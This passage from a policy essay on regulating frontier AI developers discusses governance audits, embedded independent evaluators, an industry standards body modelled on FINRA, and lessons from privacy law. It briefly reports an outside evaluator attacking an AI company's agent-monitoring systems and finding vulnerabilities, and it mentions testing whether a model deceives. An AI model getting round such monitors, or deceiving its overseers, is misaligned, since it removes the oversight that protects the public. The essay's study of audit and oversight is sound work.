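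Internal auditors could examine the models themselves, the systems around them (such as access controls), or the company's governance, including who can override a decision to block a release. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive. Findings from governance audits also stay valid longest, whereas model tests quickly go out of date as people find new ways to defeat safeguards. A governance audit would collect the evidence outsiders lack about how much power safety staff have over decisions, although the board might keep the results private.

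Auditors would have to work quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release three between annual audits. Auditors would also need independence. Internal auditors can protect secrets more easily than an outside firm can, but their careers depend on the company. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. A law that required only an internal audit department might produce auditors as ineffective as those at HBOS.

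*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, usually in the developer's own offices. This has been tried twice. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

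The Anthropic trial is encouraging because one outsider quickly found problems at a company with a comparatively well-regarded safety function. The OpenAI investigation shows that evaluators may learn little if they arrive after an incident and the company limits what they can see. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous access for evaluators and detailed public reports at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive details, but the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions.

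They also want each developer to make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to the findings. Serious concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and to the government if that failed. An officer who has to answer specific, published criticisms has a more demanding job than one who only has to hold the title. The reports could also support the officer's advice to managers. One German privacy officer got similar support by taking reluctant managers to hear the same advice from the regulator.

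Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree in advance on how to handle confidential information. Such clear terms might have helped in Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have promised to host such evaluators, but either company could withdraw. American bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have a legal right to enter, and nuclear plants must also give inspectors free office space. A legislature could give AI evaluators a similar right whether the rest of its law was vague or detailed.

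### Reasons not to rely on developers

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use protective technology to influence the law. Some of this technology helps a company avoid existing rules, but they place safety evaluations among the tools that help it shape future ones. By testing its own models and promising to act on the results, a developer presents itself as the technical authority and makes voluntary standards look like a reasonable substitute for law.

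Responding to an earlier Californian bill in 2024, Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of evaluation science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told officials in 2023 that government should concentrate on helping these immature methods develop.

Schuett and colleagues start from the same premise. A claim can be convenient for companies and still be true, and Yew and Judge don't say that evaluations are necessarily ineffective. A fairer test is whether a developer that asks for flexible rules also supports strong oversight. Amodei seems to pass it, since Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release. A sceptic could answer that a leading developer can afford strict oversight more easily than its smaller rivals can.

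A blunter objection is that developers are ordinary profit-seeking firms, whatever their founders believe. Training frontier models costs so much that developers must satisfy investors and suppliers of computing power to continue. On this view, unusual boards and safety frameworks survive only until they become expensive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and he returned within days. If so, a legislature that turns developers' frameworks into law is starting from rules the companies wrote to suit their own interests.

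Both objections are good reasons not to replace public oversight with a developer's safety function, but they don't settle how exact the law should be. In the economic model of uncertain standards, even a firm that cares only about profit takes extra care under a moderately vague law if the penalty is large enough.

The profit motive also suggests which safety staff need help from the law. Customers want a model that follows instructions reliably, so researchers who work on that can justify their budget commercially. Staff who want to delay a launch have a much weaker commercial argument when the danger is rare and customers may never notice it.

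### Who decides what "appropriate" means?

If a law requires "appropriate" resources or "reasonable" procedures, somebody has to decide what those words mean in practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an industry body that could make many of these decisions.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July 2026. He modelled it on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, adds that developers would later have to take part to release a model in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among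 the proposal's supporters.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft White House order didn't win enough support within the administration. By late September, the companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch the standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

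Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly working to set up an AI safety organization. The Chinese financial journalist 李 describes its planned work most fully in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The organization would set rules for incident reports, accredit auditors, define which models need assessment and specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made.

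The new body's standards could acquire legal force without a vote in any legislature. California's SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, and the new body would be an obvious source of them. An auditor in Illinois might consult the same standards when deciding whether a developer was in "substantial compliance". This would be legal endogeneity, but more organised than in employment law, where thousands of employers gradually copied one another.

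The case for the standards body depends partly on its money and expertise. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis says it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract the best technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. A common standard could also reduce developers' fear that rivals will gain by cutting corners.

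Prescribed steps could strengthen or weaken the position of safety staff. Staff could point to a definite standard when a manager wanted to skip a test, as in Black's example of the blocked fire exit. But executives might rely on them less to interpret the law, much as French companies could ask the privacy regulator for an answer.

Opponents object to who would write the standards. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accuses the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" and says the real dispute is over whose interests the rules protect. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has a stake in the outcome. But 李 reports a similar worry that the body writing the standards could make it harder for some competitors to take part, especially developers who publish their models for anyone to use.

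Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the fees credit-rating agencies took before the 2008 crisis from the firms whose securities they rated. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the work of defining "safe". FINRA has some protection against capture because its public governors must outnumber its industry governors and a federal agency supervises it. The planned AI body has no government supervisor, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain unspecified.

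White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Australia plans a different arrangement, with a public regulator and compulsory risk assessments, incident reports and outside evaluation of models.

### How far does the privacy precedent carry over?

The privacy officers worked in conditions that differ from those at AI developers, and the differences don't all favour the same kind of law.

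| Point | Privacy | Frontier AI | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Hundreds of thousands | A handful | Open-ended law with close supervision |
| Measures of harm | Imperfect, but breaches and complaints are common | No settled way to measure severe risks | Duties to plan and monitor over fixed limits |
| Independent profession | Large, with employers in most industries | Small, with few employers | Outside checks over reliance on staff |
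| Regulators' expertise | Built up over decades of cases | New and scarce | Hiring experts before relying on either broad standards or exact rules |
| Competitive pressure | Usually moderate | Intense | Common rules |
| Irreversible failure | Usually limited to particular people or firms | Possibly catastrophic | Checks before harm occurs |

The small number of AI developers is the best reason to expect open-ended law to work. A regulator can't discuss the meaning of "reasonable" with every company that holds personal data, but it could station a team at each frontier developer. Schuett and colleagues add that these companies are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. But having few firms also means fewer enforcement cases, so the meaning of a vague duty may take longer to become clear. A small group of firms can also more easily agree on an interpretation that suits them.

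Danger is hard to measure, which is a problem for fixed limits such as the hypothetical 5% ceiling on cyberattack tasks. Nguyen and colleagues note that models become too capable for existing tests, that developers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and that a certificate may no longer apply once a model changes. They suggest certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of individual models. But poor measurement also makes it harder to tell whether those processes work, so management-based regulation is harder to check too.

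Specialists in dangerous AI abilities have fewer potential employers than privacy officers, who can look for work at a bank, a hospital or a retailer if they quarrel with one employer. The specialists are scarce enough to bargain for good terms now, but an evaluator who expects to apply to OpenAI next year may hesitate to criticise it. Nguyen and colleagues want stable careers in evaluation, scholarships in return for public service, and rules on conflicts of interest. Until such a profession exists, lawmakers who require a safety officer can't assume that the officer will have independent colleagues and shared standards to rely on.

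Regulators need many of the same specialists as AI developers. An FTC lawyer could often compare a company's privacy promise with what it did, but deciding whether a test rules out deception by a model takes much rarer skills. The shortage of these skills makes broad standards hard to enforce and detailed rules hard to write, so it doesn't favour either approach. A legislature that copies the wording of privacy law without paying for technical staff is therefore likely to be disappointed.

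The strongest argument for exact rules is that they hold competitors to the same standard. Suppose a safeguard would delay a launch by a month. Under an open-ended duty, the head of safety has to persuade executives that the law requires the safeguard, while they worry that a rival will interpret the law more loosely. If a rule explicitly requires every developer to use the safeguard, that worry largely disappears. The advantage is smaller if an important rival operates in a country with different rules.

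The most serious reason to doubt the privacy precedent is that an AI failure could be irreversible. Publicity about breaches helped privacy officers gain influence, so their companies learned partly from failures that they and the public survived. AI developers might not get the chance to learn from the worst failures in this way.

Penalties after a disaster may also be too small, however the law is worded. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that. Fines for failing to run a test, follow a plan or give an evaluator access can change the developer's behaviour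 earlier, because a regulator can impose them before anybody is hurt.
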